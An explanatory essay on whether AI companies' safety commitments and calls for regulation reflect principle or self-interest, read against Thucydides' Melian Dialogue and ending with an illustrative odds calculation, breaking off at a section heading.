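# The Melian Dialogue and AI developers' safety commitments: telling principle from self-interest

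## What AI developers have promised, and why some see self-interest in it

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do, or refrain from doing, something to reduce harm. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made many such commitments. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, publish their findings and, in some cases, hold a model back if they cannot make it safe. Most of these promises carry no penalty if broken, and the companies compete for customers, staff and investment. Observers therefore disagree about whether the commitments come from concern about harm or from business interest, and governments have to decide how far to rely on them.

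The disagreement became a public quarrel on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX (which runs the lab formerly called xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Late that night David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms it should restrain.

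The charge of self-interest probably did not surprise Amodei, whose essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) noted that Anthropic's earlier advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The charge was already circulating before September. In February, the RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) called strict regulation "less a brake than a moat" for such a large company, though it allowed that Anthropic might be more earnest about safety than its rivals.

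In 416 BC Athens demanded that the small neutral island of Melos submit to its empire. When the Melians refused, the Athenians besieged their city, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. In the Melian Dialogue, which the historian Thucydides sets before the siege, the Athenian envoys put aside talk of justice and speak only of power and safety. Many readers have concluded that talk of justice is always really about power and safety, which is why people who suspect that moral language hides self-interest cite the episode. Applied to AI companies, this suspicion may be called the disguise reading, the claim that a speaker's moral language hides a pursuit of power or profit that really explains the conduct.

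### The main families of commitment

The White House obtained the first large set of joint promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration; eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the list. The companies would:

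- test models by attacking them as an adversary would, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
- protect model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society;
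- and build AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

Some of the terms favored the companies that signed. The July text covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so, read literally, it didn't apply to a model slightly less powerful than the leader's. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Nobody set up a way to check compliance, and only the pledge on public reporting required companies to disclose what they had done. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The commitments remained in place after President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

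In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more demanding set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an international summit in Seoul. They included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American ones. Each agreed to publish a document stating at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point, a kind of promise the White House list had not contained.

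The frontier safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised had precedents. Such a framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework the following May. All three use an if-then form, in which the company names a capability, such as substantially helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, describes how it will test for it, and states which protections it will have in place before going further with a model that shows it. The company sets the thresholds, runs much of the testing and can amend the policy, which is one reason sceptics find the frameworks less reassuring than they look on paper.

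The newest joint promise came in the same weeks as the quarrel. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

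Calls for regulation are unusual among these commitments because the company promises little itself and asks the state to bind it along with its competitors. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how much AI systems may speed up the building of their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. A draft federal bill from Anthropic had leaked the month before. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill shows what you are asking for, and that this bill's terms were bad.

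### What has legal force

None of the joint pledges is legally binding. Kanchwala (2026) noted this about the September accord in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and it is also true of the White House and Seoul commitments. Legislators have, however, adopted parts of the pledges.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report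 serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026.

Testing, incident reporting and publishing a framework began as voluntary promises and are now legal duties in at least one large market. Companies still have much discretion. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer sets the thresholds and may change them if it publishes the revised framework with its reasons. None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models.

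In his September essay, Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and he compared them to the supervisors who sit inside some banks. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objected that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that resists. Without that backing, Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineer at the next desk earns will sooner or later apply for the engineer's job. This seems a fair objection to the voluntary commitment. It has less force against the whole proposal, because Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and in November he put embedded evaluators on his list for legislation. Even if the law required such access, it would still matter who employs and pays the evaluators.

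### Who holds which position

According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly made the charge of regulatory capture, pointing out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead in place. If every company must keep to the same pace, the companies that are ahead when the rule begins stay ahead. A firm with billions in revenue can also afford audits and paperwork more easily than a start-up can. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks instead prefers product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause and need no regulator's approval beforehand.

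The investor Gavin Baker thinks Amodei is sincere but adds that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Karpf also accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He does not credit Altman or Musk with genuine concern.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) distinguished three versions of the accusation that safety talk is a corporate plot: that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, that they use it to distract from present harms, and that they want rules that shut out competitors. He called all three clearly false, mainly because independent experts share the worry and because the executives voiced it before they had companies to promote.

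Not everyone simply trusts or distrusts the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the danger at least as serious as Amodei does but finds the remedies too weak. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Sacks distrusts the companies because they ask for regulation, while Mowshowitz and Lifland fault Anthropic for asking for too little. Each complaint may be right about a particular proposal. But if someone would count both a strong bill and a weak one as proof of self-interest, no bill could be evidence against their view.

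The critics have interests too. Sacks, Gurley and Baker invest in technology companies, and Olson lists business executives wary of competition and advocates of cheaper open models among those who fear new rules. Those interests do not make them wrong, any more than Anthropic's commercial position makes Amodei wrong. Sometimes a critic's own interests conflict. Joe Lonsdale has money in Anthropic and should profit if regulation protects it, yet according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he warns that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly. His venture firm also backs younger companies, which such rules might burden.

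### Three questions and four explanations

A good deal of the dispute comes from people answering different questions as though they were one:

1. Does the speaker believe that the danger is real?
2. Does that belief explain the commitment?
3. Will the company keep the commitment when it costs something?

Alexander's case is mostly about belief. Someone could accept all of it and still think that commercial calculation shaped a particular bill, which is roughly Baker and Karpf's position. Sacks's dare is about what a company does when acting on its stated beliefs would put it at a disadvantage, and he proposes to infer its motive from the result. That inference is weaker than it sounds. A company whose leaders did not believe in the danger would decline to slow down alone, but so might one whose leaders firmly believed in it and expected less careful rivals to take the lead. Executives who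 think the danger is overblown may also keep a promise scrupulously because a Californian court could fine them for breaking it. And a broken promise need not mean that anyone was insincere. Wang and colleagues observe that even well-intentioned companies can have trouble with voluntary measures that depend on the rest of the supply chain acting too.

A company keeps or breaks a safety commitment as a whole, but its founders, investors, lawyers and researchers have their own beliefs and may have supported the same policy for quite different reasons.

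There are four possible explanations for a safety commitment. It is sincere if the people responsible made it because they believe in the danger, and would have made it without expecting any commercial benefit. It is strategic if they made it for what it would bring the company, such as customers or convenient regulation, and would have made it even if they thought the danger slight. Motives are mixed when concern for safety and self-interest both contribute. For instance, concern might be the reason a company has a policy at all, while commercial pressure determines how strict it is. Finally, the speakers may be self-deceived. They report their motives honestly but are mistaken about them, because self-interest has influenced which arguments they find convincing. A whole company could become self-deceived without anyone changing their mind, if staff who cannot reconcile a profitable decision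 with their principles resign and the others stay. Karpf comes close to this explanation when he warns that good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways".

Anthropic's stated strategy makes the four unusually hard to tell apart. Amodei argues that a careful company can draw the rest of the industry towards better practice, which he calls a "race to the top", and that it has more influence when it is ahead. For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. If this is right, commercial success is a means to safety, and a commitment that attracts staff is working as intended. But a self-deceived leader could use the same reasoning to count every commercial gain as a gain for safety. Amodei acknowledges at least one drawback,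 which is that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

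## What the Melian Dialogue says about justice and interest

The Athenians in the Melian Dialogue are an odd example of hidden self-interest, because they are mostly open about theirs. They tell the Melians that they have come for the good of their empire, and they decline to offer a nobler reason. They accuse Sparta of passing off self-interest as justice. Thucydides describes that kind of pretence more fully elsewhere in his history, and those passages would be better examples of disguised self-interest than the Melian Dialogue.

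Thucydides was an Athenian general who spent twenty years in exile after failing to save the city of Amphipolis. He wrote a history of the Peloponnesian War, which Athens and its island empire fought against Sparta and its allies from 431 to 404 BC. Scholars cite the history by book and chapter, and the Dialogue and the siege that followed it are at 5.84 to 5.116. Most of the commonly quoted English phrases come from Richard Crawley's translation, *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), and Fordham University hosts his version of the whole Dialogue online.

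### The talks and the siege

Melos was a Spartan colony and the one sizeable island in the Aegean that Athens did not control. At first the Melians took neither side in the war, but Thucydides writes that they became openly hostile after the Athenians plundered their land. In the summer of 416 Athens sent 38 ships, eight of them from its allies Chios and Lesbos, and more than 3,000 soldiers. (Crawley gives 1,600 heavy infantry from Athens, while Charles Forster Smith's translation of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919) gives 1,200.) Before doing any damage, the generals Cleomedes and Tisias sent envoys to ask the Melians to surrender.

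The Melian leaders do not let the Athenian envoys speak to the people, and instead hear them in a closed meeting of officials and leading citizens. At 5.85 the Athenians say they know the leaders are afraid that a long, persuasive speech would win over the crowd before anyone could answer it. They propose that the Melians make no speeches either, and interrupt whenever they disagree. The Melians accept, but point out that the invading army is at odds with the offer of calm discussion. They expect war if they win the argument about right and so refuse to submit, and slavery if they lose it.

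At 5.89 the Athenians set the terms of the debate. They will not claim a right to their empire because they defeated Persia, or say that Melos has wronged them, since no one would believe such a speech. In return, the Melians must not plead that they have done Athens no harm. The Athenians say both sides know that right is in question only between equals in power, and that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

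Crawley's "equals in power" is a loose translation of a Greek phrase closer to "equal compulsion". *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue* (Bosworth 2009, first published 1993) argues that this is different from equal strength. States settle a dispute on terms of justice when circumstances press both of them to settle. In 421 Athens and Sparta both had strong reasons to want peace, and they could work out terms that each called fair. In 425, when Athens had cut off a Spartan force on the island of Sphacteria, only Sparta needed peace, and Athens demanded territory. On this reading, a weak state can get justice from a strong one that needs something from it, but Melos had nothing that Athens needed.

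The Melians reply in terms of interest because the Athenians have ruled out anything else. At 5.90 they argue that Athens should not destroy "our common protection", meaning the freedom of anyone in danger to appeal to what is fair, and even to get some benefit from an argument that falls short of proof. They add that Athens has as much at stake in this as anyone, since its own fall would invite terrible revenge. This argument could move even an Athenian who doesn't love justice, provided he is unsure that Athens will always be strong. The Athenians answer that they are content to take the risk, because a rival empire like Sparta is less terrible to a beaten enemy than rebellious subjects would be.

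Much of what follows is a dispute about what Athens' interest requires. Alker (1980), in *The Dialectical Logic of Thucydides' Melian Dialogue*, set out part of it in symbols, using the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's rules for debates in which a reason normally supports a conclusion but may fail in a special case. The Athenians assert that Melian submission serves Athens (P) and that it also serves Melos. When the Melians question both claims, the Athenians reply that Melos would escape the worst and that Athens would gain more from a surviving subject than from a destroyed city. The Melians then make what Rescher calls a weak distinction. They leave the Athenian aim of empire (Q) unchallenged but add a condition, friendly neutrality (N). P may normally follow from Q, but its denial follows from Q and N together, because a friendly neutral need not submit for the empire to be safe. The Athenians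 now have to attack the added condition, so they argue that their subjects would see a free island's friendship as a sign of Athenian weakness and its hatred as a sign of Athenian power.

The Melians argue that Athens is making enemies, because every neutral state that sees this attack will expect to be next. The Athenians reply that they worry little about mainland states and a good deal about islanders and resentful subjects. Both sides are arguing here from Athens's interest, yet they disagree about what Athens should do. An Athenian who cared only about the empire might have left Melos alone. Similarly, you can't tell from an AI company's desire for profit whether it will adopt a strict safety policy or a lax one.

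The Melians turn next to hope, the gods and Sparta. They say the gods may favor them because they are "just men fighting against unjust", and the Spartans are bound to help their own colonists, if only out of shame. The Athenians reply at 5.105 that they believe the gods rule wherever they can "by a necessary law of their nature", and know that men do. They add that Athens did not make this law and was not the first to act on it, and that the Melians, given the same power, "would do the same as we do".

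This is an ancient form of the necessity argument, the claim that a speaker has no real choice because anyone in the same position would act the same way. AI executives argue along similar lines when they say that a less careful rival would build the same system anyway. But even if every state as strong as Athens would have attacked Melos, each might still have been able to refrain, just as a driver can keep to the speed limit on a road where everybody speeds. Thucydides' own account also makes it doubtful that anyone in the same position would act the same way. In 427 the Athenian assembly condemned to death all the men of Mytilene, an ally that had revolted, and changed its mind the next day, although Athens had the same power over Mytilene on both days.

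The Athenians are scornful of Sparta. They say the Spartans are the worthiest men alive where their own interests or laws are concerned, but that towards others they consider "what is agreeable honourable, and what is expedient just" more openly than any other people the Athenians know. The Melians appeal to Sparta's interest instead of defending its honor. They answer that Sparta will come to Melos because a city that betrays its colonists loses the confidence of its friends. The Athenians reply that Spartans look for superior strength before they help anyone and will not cross to an island while Athens commands the sea.

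In parting, the Athenians describe their terms as moderate, since Melos would keep its land and pay tribute as an ally. They warn the Melians not to let the word "disgrace" lead them to disaster. The Melians refuse to give up in a moment the freedom of a city seven hundred years old, and again offer to be neutral.

The Athenians built a wall around the city and left part of their force to guard it. The Melians broke into the siege lines twice and carried off grain the first time. That winter reinforcements arrived from Athens, some people inside the city betrayed it, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. Sparta had not sent help. Thucydides reports the killings and the enslavement without comment (5.116), and adds that Athens later sent five hundred colonists. By 414 the comic playwright Aristophanes could mention "Melian hunger" and expect an Athenian audience to understand.

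### Where Thucydides does describe moral cover

The Athenians at Melos fit the disguise reading badly, since they give a discreditable reason and leave out the moral language. Their remarks about speeches support it better. When they say that they could talk about Persia or Melian wrongdoing, they imply that Athenians did talk that way, and what they say about the crowd implies that they would have spoken differently in public. So these envoys may well have thought of their city's usual justifications as things to say for effect. In Crawley's translation they even call these justifications "specious pretences". The Greek is milder, closer to Bosworth's "pretty words", and pretty words may still be true. The envoys also don't say that the Athenians who heard the justifications at home were unconvinced.

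Sixteen years earlier, other Athenian envoys had used the argument from Persia in earnest. Speaking at Sparta in 432, as Athens' critics pressed for war, they recalled their city's service against the Persians and said they had believed themselves worthy to rule. They also admitted that "fear, honor, and interest" were their motives for keeping the empire (1.76). Sparta too had thought Athens worthy until now, they said, "when calculations of interest have made you take up the cry of justice". They added that nobody had ever let justice stop him from taking what he could get by force. This is nearly the modern form of the disguise reading, but the envoys were defending an empire against complaints, and they had as much to gain from accusing the Spartans of self-interest as the Spartans had from talking about justice.

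The same speakers go on to praise rulers who "respect justice more than their position compels them to do". Their example is Athens, which they say settled disputes with its allies under impartial laws when it could have used force. Whether or not Athens deserved the praise, doing more than one's circumstances require would count against the disguise reading.

At the same gathering, the Corinthians complained that they had warned Sparta about Athens time after time, and that the Spartans had suspected them of private interest "instead of taking the trouble to ascertain the worth of our communications" (Thucydides 1.68). Corinth did have a private interest, since it was quarrelling with Athens over Corinthian colonies, but its warnings could still have been sound. Likewise, an AI company that profits from fear of AI may be right about the danger.

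Thucydides, writing in his own voice at 1.23, says that he will set out each side's complaints, but that the real cause of the war was "the one which was formally most kept out of sight" (Crawley's translation, from Hanover College's online selection). He identifies that cause as Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. This partly supports the disguise reading, although he doesn't say that the complaints were false. The motive Sparta kept out of sight was fear, which is different from greed.

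The most useful passage for the disguise reading is 3.82, on the civil wars that broke out in Corcyra in 427 and later spread across the Greek world. The leaders of one party spoke of political equality for the people and those of the other spoke of moderate aristocracy, but both "sought prizes for themselves in those public interests which they pretended to cherish". People began to call recklessness courage and caution cowardice. Thucydides traces all of this to a lust for power that came from greed and ambition.

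Even here he writes that cities and individuals "have better sentiments" in peace and prosperity, because they are under less pressure from necessity, so he doesn't present hypocrisy as the permanent condition of politics. He also treats suspicion as part of the disorder. People thought it clever to succeed in a plot and cleverer still to detect one. The stronger party met an opponent's fair proposals with precautions, and no promise or oath could end the quarrel because nobody relied on them. So 3.82 shows that leaders use fine words for selfish ends, but also that people can't settle their quarrels when everyone takes this for granted. Chapter 3.84, which many editors think another writer added, contains a version of the Melians' argument, that people bent on revenge do away with general laws they may one day need themselves.

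The debate on Mytilene suggests that people may also present moral motives as self-interest. Cleon, who wanted to carry out the massacre, told the assembly that it would be both just and expedient. His opponent Diodotus asked the Athenians to set aside the Mytileneans' guilt and consider only what was good for Athens, which he said was to spare most of them. Diodotus narrowly won. He had also said that in Athens even a good adviser must deceive people to be believed, and some readers have wondered whether he argued from interest to conceal his compassion. Someone at an AI company who wants a safety measure for moral reasons might similarly recommend it to the board as good business.

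Thucydides reports conduct that supports the charge against Sparta. After the small city of Plataea surrendered to the Spartans in 427, its defenders pleaded for their lives. In Thucydides' version of the speech, they warned their judges against making immediate interest and Theban hatred "the test of justice". The Spartans executed them, and Thucydides says (3.68) that they did so mainly to please the Thebans, whom they thought useful for the war. On this evidence, the Athenians at Melos were not simply slandering a rival, though they had an obvious motive to do so.

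### Rival readings of the Dialogue

According to Alker, most scholars of international relations in 1980 were realists about Thucydides. Realists hold that states pursue power and security and that moral argument has little effect on what they do. Alker had shared their view until he began to assign the whole history to students. The realist reading has some support in the text, since Thucydides says the true cause of the war was power and fear, and the Athenians at Melos were right that Sparta would not help. But realists treat the envoys' words as Thucydides' own view, though he wrote the Melians' side as well. They also tend to stop at the end of Book 5. In the next two books the Athenians, who had lectured the Melians on the danger of hope, invade Sicily with enormous hopes and lose both army and fleet. Alker came to think that Thucydides built his history partly as drama and meant readers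 to draw practical, moral lessons from it.

Bosworth calls the Athenian envoys' frankness humane. The assembly in Athens had already voted for the expedition and given the generals their orders. Athens had recently exiled or fined commanders who disappointed it in Sicily, so generals who went home saying that the Melians had justice on their side would have been in serious trouble. The only open question was whether Melos would submit or fight, as Thomas Hobbes pointed out in 1629. Melos had perhaps 3,000 inhabitants, about as many as there were soldiers in the invading force. Its ruling few stood to lose most from submission, and they kept the envoys away from ordinary Melians who might have preferred to give in. Bosworth thinks that only the bluntest language had a chance of persuading these rulers, and that nobody would have died if it had worked.

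He compares Melos with Scione, a city on a peninsula in northern Greece. The Spartan general Brasidas had gone from city to city there promising liberation from Athens. Scione revolted in 423, and Brasidas praised its people lavishly, then took most of his troops on another campaign. Sparta abandoned the city in the peace of 421, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Brasidas is a much better example for the disguise reading than the envoys at Melos, since he used the language of freedom to draw allies away from Athens. Yet he may have meant what he said. He died before the peace, and the government in Sparta gave Scione up.

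Bosworth goes further and infers that Thucydides blamed the Melians for holding out. When Thracian mercenaries massacred the townspeople of Mycalessus, including the boys in a school, Thucydides wrote that the disaster deserved as much lamentation as anything in the war. He wrote nothing of the kind about Melos. The contrast is real, but his silence is weak evidence for such a harsh judgment, since he may have thought that the facts needed no comment.

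*Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue* (James, 2024) argues, in reply to Bosworth, that the worth of advice can depend on who gives it. James takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A kidnapper tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he will not return theirs unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay him. A police officer could give the parents much the same advice without discredit. It is discreditable from the kidnapper because he chose to make the child's return depend on payment, yet talks as though this were outside his control. The Athenians do the same when they advise the Melians to avoid a destruction that they themselves are threatening.

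James finds this evasion in the envoys' vocabulary. They apply words for deliberation to the Melians seven times and never to themselves. They describe the Melians as having a choice and themselves as following a law of nature.

If Bosworth is right that the envoys had no authority to withdraw, they look less like the kidnapper than like his messengers. James answers that the envoys never say they lack this authority. They say "we" about the attack, the empire and even the victory over Persia, which most of them were too young to have seen. Greek speakers could distance themselves from their city's acts, as the Thebans did at Plataea when they blamed a former ruling clique for siding with Persia. James claims only to describe how Thucydides presents the envoys, and he seems right about that. Bosworth could still be right that surrender was good advice, even if the envoys had no business giving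 it.

James also accuses the Athenians of hypocrisy. They tell the Melians that resisting a far stronger enemy is folly, but Athens celebrated its own ancestors for doing that. Aeschylus gave the Persians at least 1,000 ships at the battle of Salamis and the Greeks about 300, and Athenian orators were still boasting of such odds a century later. Bosworth rejects the comparison, because in 480 Athens had allies, the most formidable navy in Greece and the option of mass emigration. This seems a fair estimate of the odds, but it doesn't quite answer James, whose point is that Athenians praised their ancestors for disregarding the odds.

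James's observation that the envoys' realism contains moral claims matters most for the disguise reading. The envoys say they have put questions of right aside, but then they tell the Melians to value safety before honor. They add that ruin from folly brings a disgrace "more disgraceful" than ruin from bad luck. If James is right, the Athenians use talk of nature and necessity to disguise their own responsibility, which means that hard-headed language can be a cover just as moral language can.

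The envoys also had strategic reasons to sound ruthless. They tell the Melians that leaving the island free would make Athens look weak to its subjects, and an envoy who wants a quick surrender gains by seeming immovable. Blunt talk of self-interest may therefore be no more sincere than talk of justice. A critic who treats an AI executive's remarks about profit as candid, and the same person's remarks about safety as marketing, needs a further reason to treat them differently.

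Friedrich Nietzsche used the Dialogue to explain how justice began. In section 92 of *Human, All Too Human* (1878), he credited Thucydides with seeing that justice arises between parties of roughly equal power. A fight would hurt both and settle nothing, so they bargain, and each gives the other what the other values more. Nietzsche counted revenge and gratitude as exchanges too, and traced all three to self-preservation. Over time, in his account, people forgot the original purpose of justice and taught their children to admire just acts, which came to look unselfish.

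Like the realists, Nietzsche treats the envoys' opinion as Thucydides' own. His theory differs from the disguise reading because people who have forgotten why fairness arose are not hiding anything, and they may keep a bargain even when it hurts their own interests. The theory leaves unclear why the stronger side should go on being fair once the balance of power has gone. The Melians had offered one reason at 5.90, that the strong may one day be weak.

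### What the Dialogue is evidence of

Anyone who infers motives from the Dialogue is relying on Thucydides' report of a closed meeting held in 416 BC, while he was in exile, which he did not attend. At 1.22 he says that he heard some speeches himself and learned of others from informants, and that the exact words were hard to remember. So he had his speakers say what he thought each occasion called for, keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had really said. These two aims can conflict, and scholars still disagree about how much he invented.

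The ancient critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus complained that such arguments were not fit for Athenians to use with Greeks they had freed from the Persians. The nineteenth-century historian George Grote thought a civilized conqueror would have offered some justification, even a sham one, and concluded that Thucydides composed the exchange for dramatic effect. Both judged the dialogue by how they thought Athenians ought to talk. Bosworth believes something like this dialogue took place. Dozens of Melians probably attended, and the envoys reported to their generals, so the gist could have reached Thucydides through several people. He accepts the real conversation must have been less artful and less balanced.

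The Dialogue is good evidence of how one very well-informed Athenian understood the reasoning of an imperial power, but much weaker evidence of why Athens attacked Melos. The assembly made that decision, and Thucydides reports no debate about it, though he reports debates about Mytilene and Sicily. Some Athenians may have voted for the expedition because they feared revolt, and others because they hoped for land.

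Some evidence about Athenian motives survives outside the Dialogue. Thucydides records at 3.91 that Athens had already tried to subdue Melos in 426, when Nicias took sixty ships and 2,000 heavy infantry there, ravaged the land, failed to get a surrender and sailed on to fight in Boeotia. Athens was at war with Sparta then, and might reasonably have been uneasy about a neutral Spartan colony in the Aegean. *Athens and Melos*, a reference article, notes that Athens invaded in 416 during a general peace, when that excuse was weaker.

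A marble inscription shows that Athens also wanted money from Melos. In 425/4 the assembly ordered new and generally higher assessments of the tribute that cities paid to Athens. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC* translates the list and shows what each city had paid in the 430s. Melos is listed at 15 talents, the same as Naxos and Andros, and the space for its earlier payments is blank. Athens was claiming tribute from an island it did not control, as it was from many others that year.

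The Athenians probably did not besiege Melos for this revenue alone. The Melian share was about one percent of a total assessment of at least 1,460 talents. If a warship's crew cost around a talent a month, a common estimate, the thirty Athenian ships would have used up a year's Melian tribute in about two weeks. The figures fit better with the envoys' argument about the effect on Athens's subjects. Harbors may also have mattered, because warships of the period had to put in almost every day for food and rest. The envoys speak bluntly but never mention harbors, so they may not have listed all of their city's interests.

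Another inscription, found at Sparta, has led some historians to think that Melos was less neutral than it claimed. It lists contributions to Sparta's war fund, including two from "the Melians", one of them twenty minas of silver, or about 12.5 kilograms. If the Melians gave this money before Nicias' raid in 426, Athens had a grievance when it first attacked. If they gave it soon afterwards, they were responding to the raid. The date is disputed. CHANGE's *Chios*, an Oxford database entry about other donors on the stone, puts it between about 427 and 412, whereas *Athens and Melos* describes it as very uncertain and probably much later. If it is later than 405, the donors were Melians whom Sparta had by then restored to their island, and the gift has no bearing on the siege. Even an early date would not show that Athens acted from grievance alone, since it could also have wanted to rule the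 island.

Xenophon, who continued Thucydides' history, writes that the Athenians lost their last fleet in 405 and were terrified of suffering what they had done to the Melians and others. At the end of the war, the Spartan commander Lysander gathered the Melians he could find and gave them back their island. Sparta helped its kin eleven years late, when it had little to lose by doing so, so we can infer almost nothing from this about whether the Athenians had judged Spartan motives correctly.

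Athens surrendered in 404 BC, and Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy it. According to Xenophon, the Spartans refused to enslave a Greek city that had done great service when Greece was in its worst danger, the Persian invasion. Some historians suspect that they wanted to keep Athens as a counterweight to Thebes. Whatever their motive, the Spartans cited Athens' record against Persia, which the Athenian envoys at Melos had declined to bring up, saying nobody would believe them.

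## What theory says could separate principle from interest

Gratitude for Athens' service against Persia and fear of Thebes would both have led the Spartans to spare Athens, so we can't tell from their decision alone which motive moved them. Explanations that predict the same behavior are observationally equivalent, and we can't choose between them by watching more of that behavior. The same problem arises with AI companies whenever safety is good for business. A company whose leaders fear their own models will publish a safety policy. A company whose leaders think the danger is slight will also publish one, possibly with identical wording, if they want to recruit researchers who worry about the danger, sell to cautious banks or prevent a stricter law.

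Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) gives two readings of AI companies' latest appeal for regulation. It quotes Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios, who took the appeal as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves, or each other, to control what they are building. It then adds that perhaps the companies just want to protect their market position and block new competitors. Both readings fit the appeal equally well, so to choose between them we need another fact that is more probable on one reading than on the other.

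### Weighing evidence with odds

Probability theory has a rule for how much such a fact should change someone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives to sincerity over strategy before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the company is sincere, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the company is strategic.

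Suppose an observer starts at even odds. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them for any AI company.

| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety policy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Keeps an expensive promise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
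| Keeps it, when reputation repays the expense | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Breaks an expensive promise | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |

The observer learns almost nothing from the published policy, however good it is, because nearly any company would publish one. A kept promise is much better evidence if the company gave up a lot to keep it. But if the company can expect to make up the loss through a better reputation, a strategic company becomes four times as likely to keep the promise, while a sincere company behaves the same way. The observer should then be 60% confident that the company is sincere, instead of 86%. So the observer has to ask both how much a company gave up and whether a company that didn't care about safety would have given it up too.

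People who start from different odds can reason correctly from the same act and still disagree. Someone who gave sincerity a 10% chance should move to 40% after the expensive promise, while someone who gave it 90% should move to 98%. Both should become more confident, though, and a sceptic whose estimate doesn't change should explain why.

Weak evidence can add up, but only if each piece is independent of the others. Ten independent published policies, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise an observer's confidence from 50% to about 63%. Ten policies from one company are not independent, because whatever led a strategic company to publish the first would probably lead it to publish the rest.

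The rule works for any pair of explanations, including mixed motives and self-deception. A company with mixed motives will probably keep its promises until the sacrifice becomes too large, so the sacrifices it makes are evidence of how much it cares as well as whether it does. Self-deception is harder to detect because self-deceived leaders would express the same fears in private as in public, so their private messages would look like those of sincere leaders. The difference would show, if anywhere, when keeping a promise required a large sacrifice and the self-deceived leaders became convinced that it no longer applied.

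### Cheap talk and costly signals

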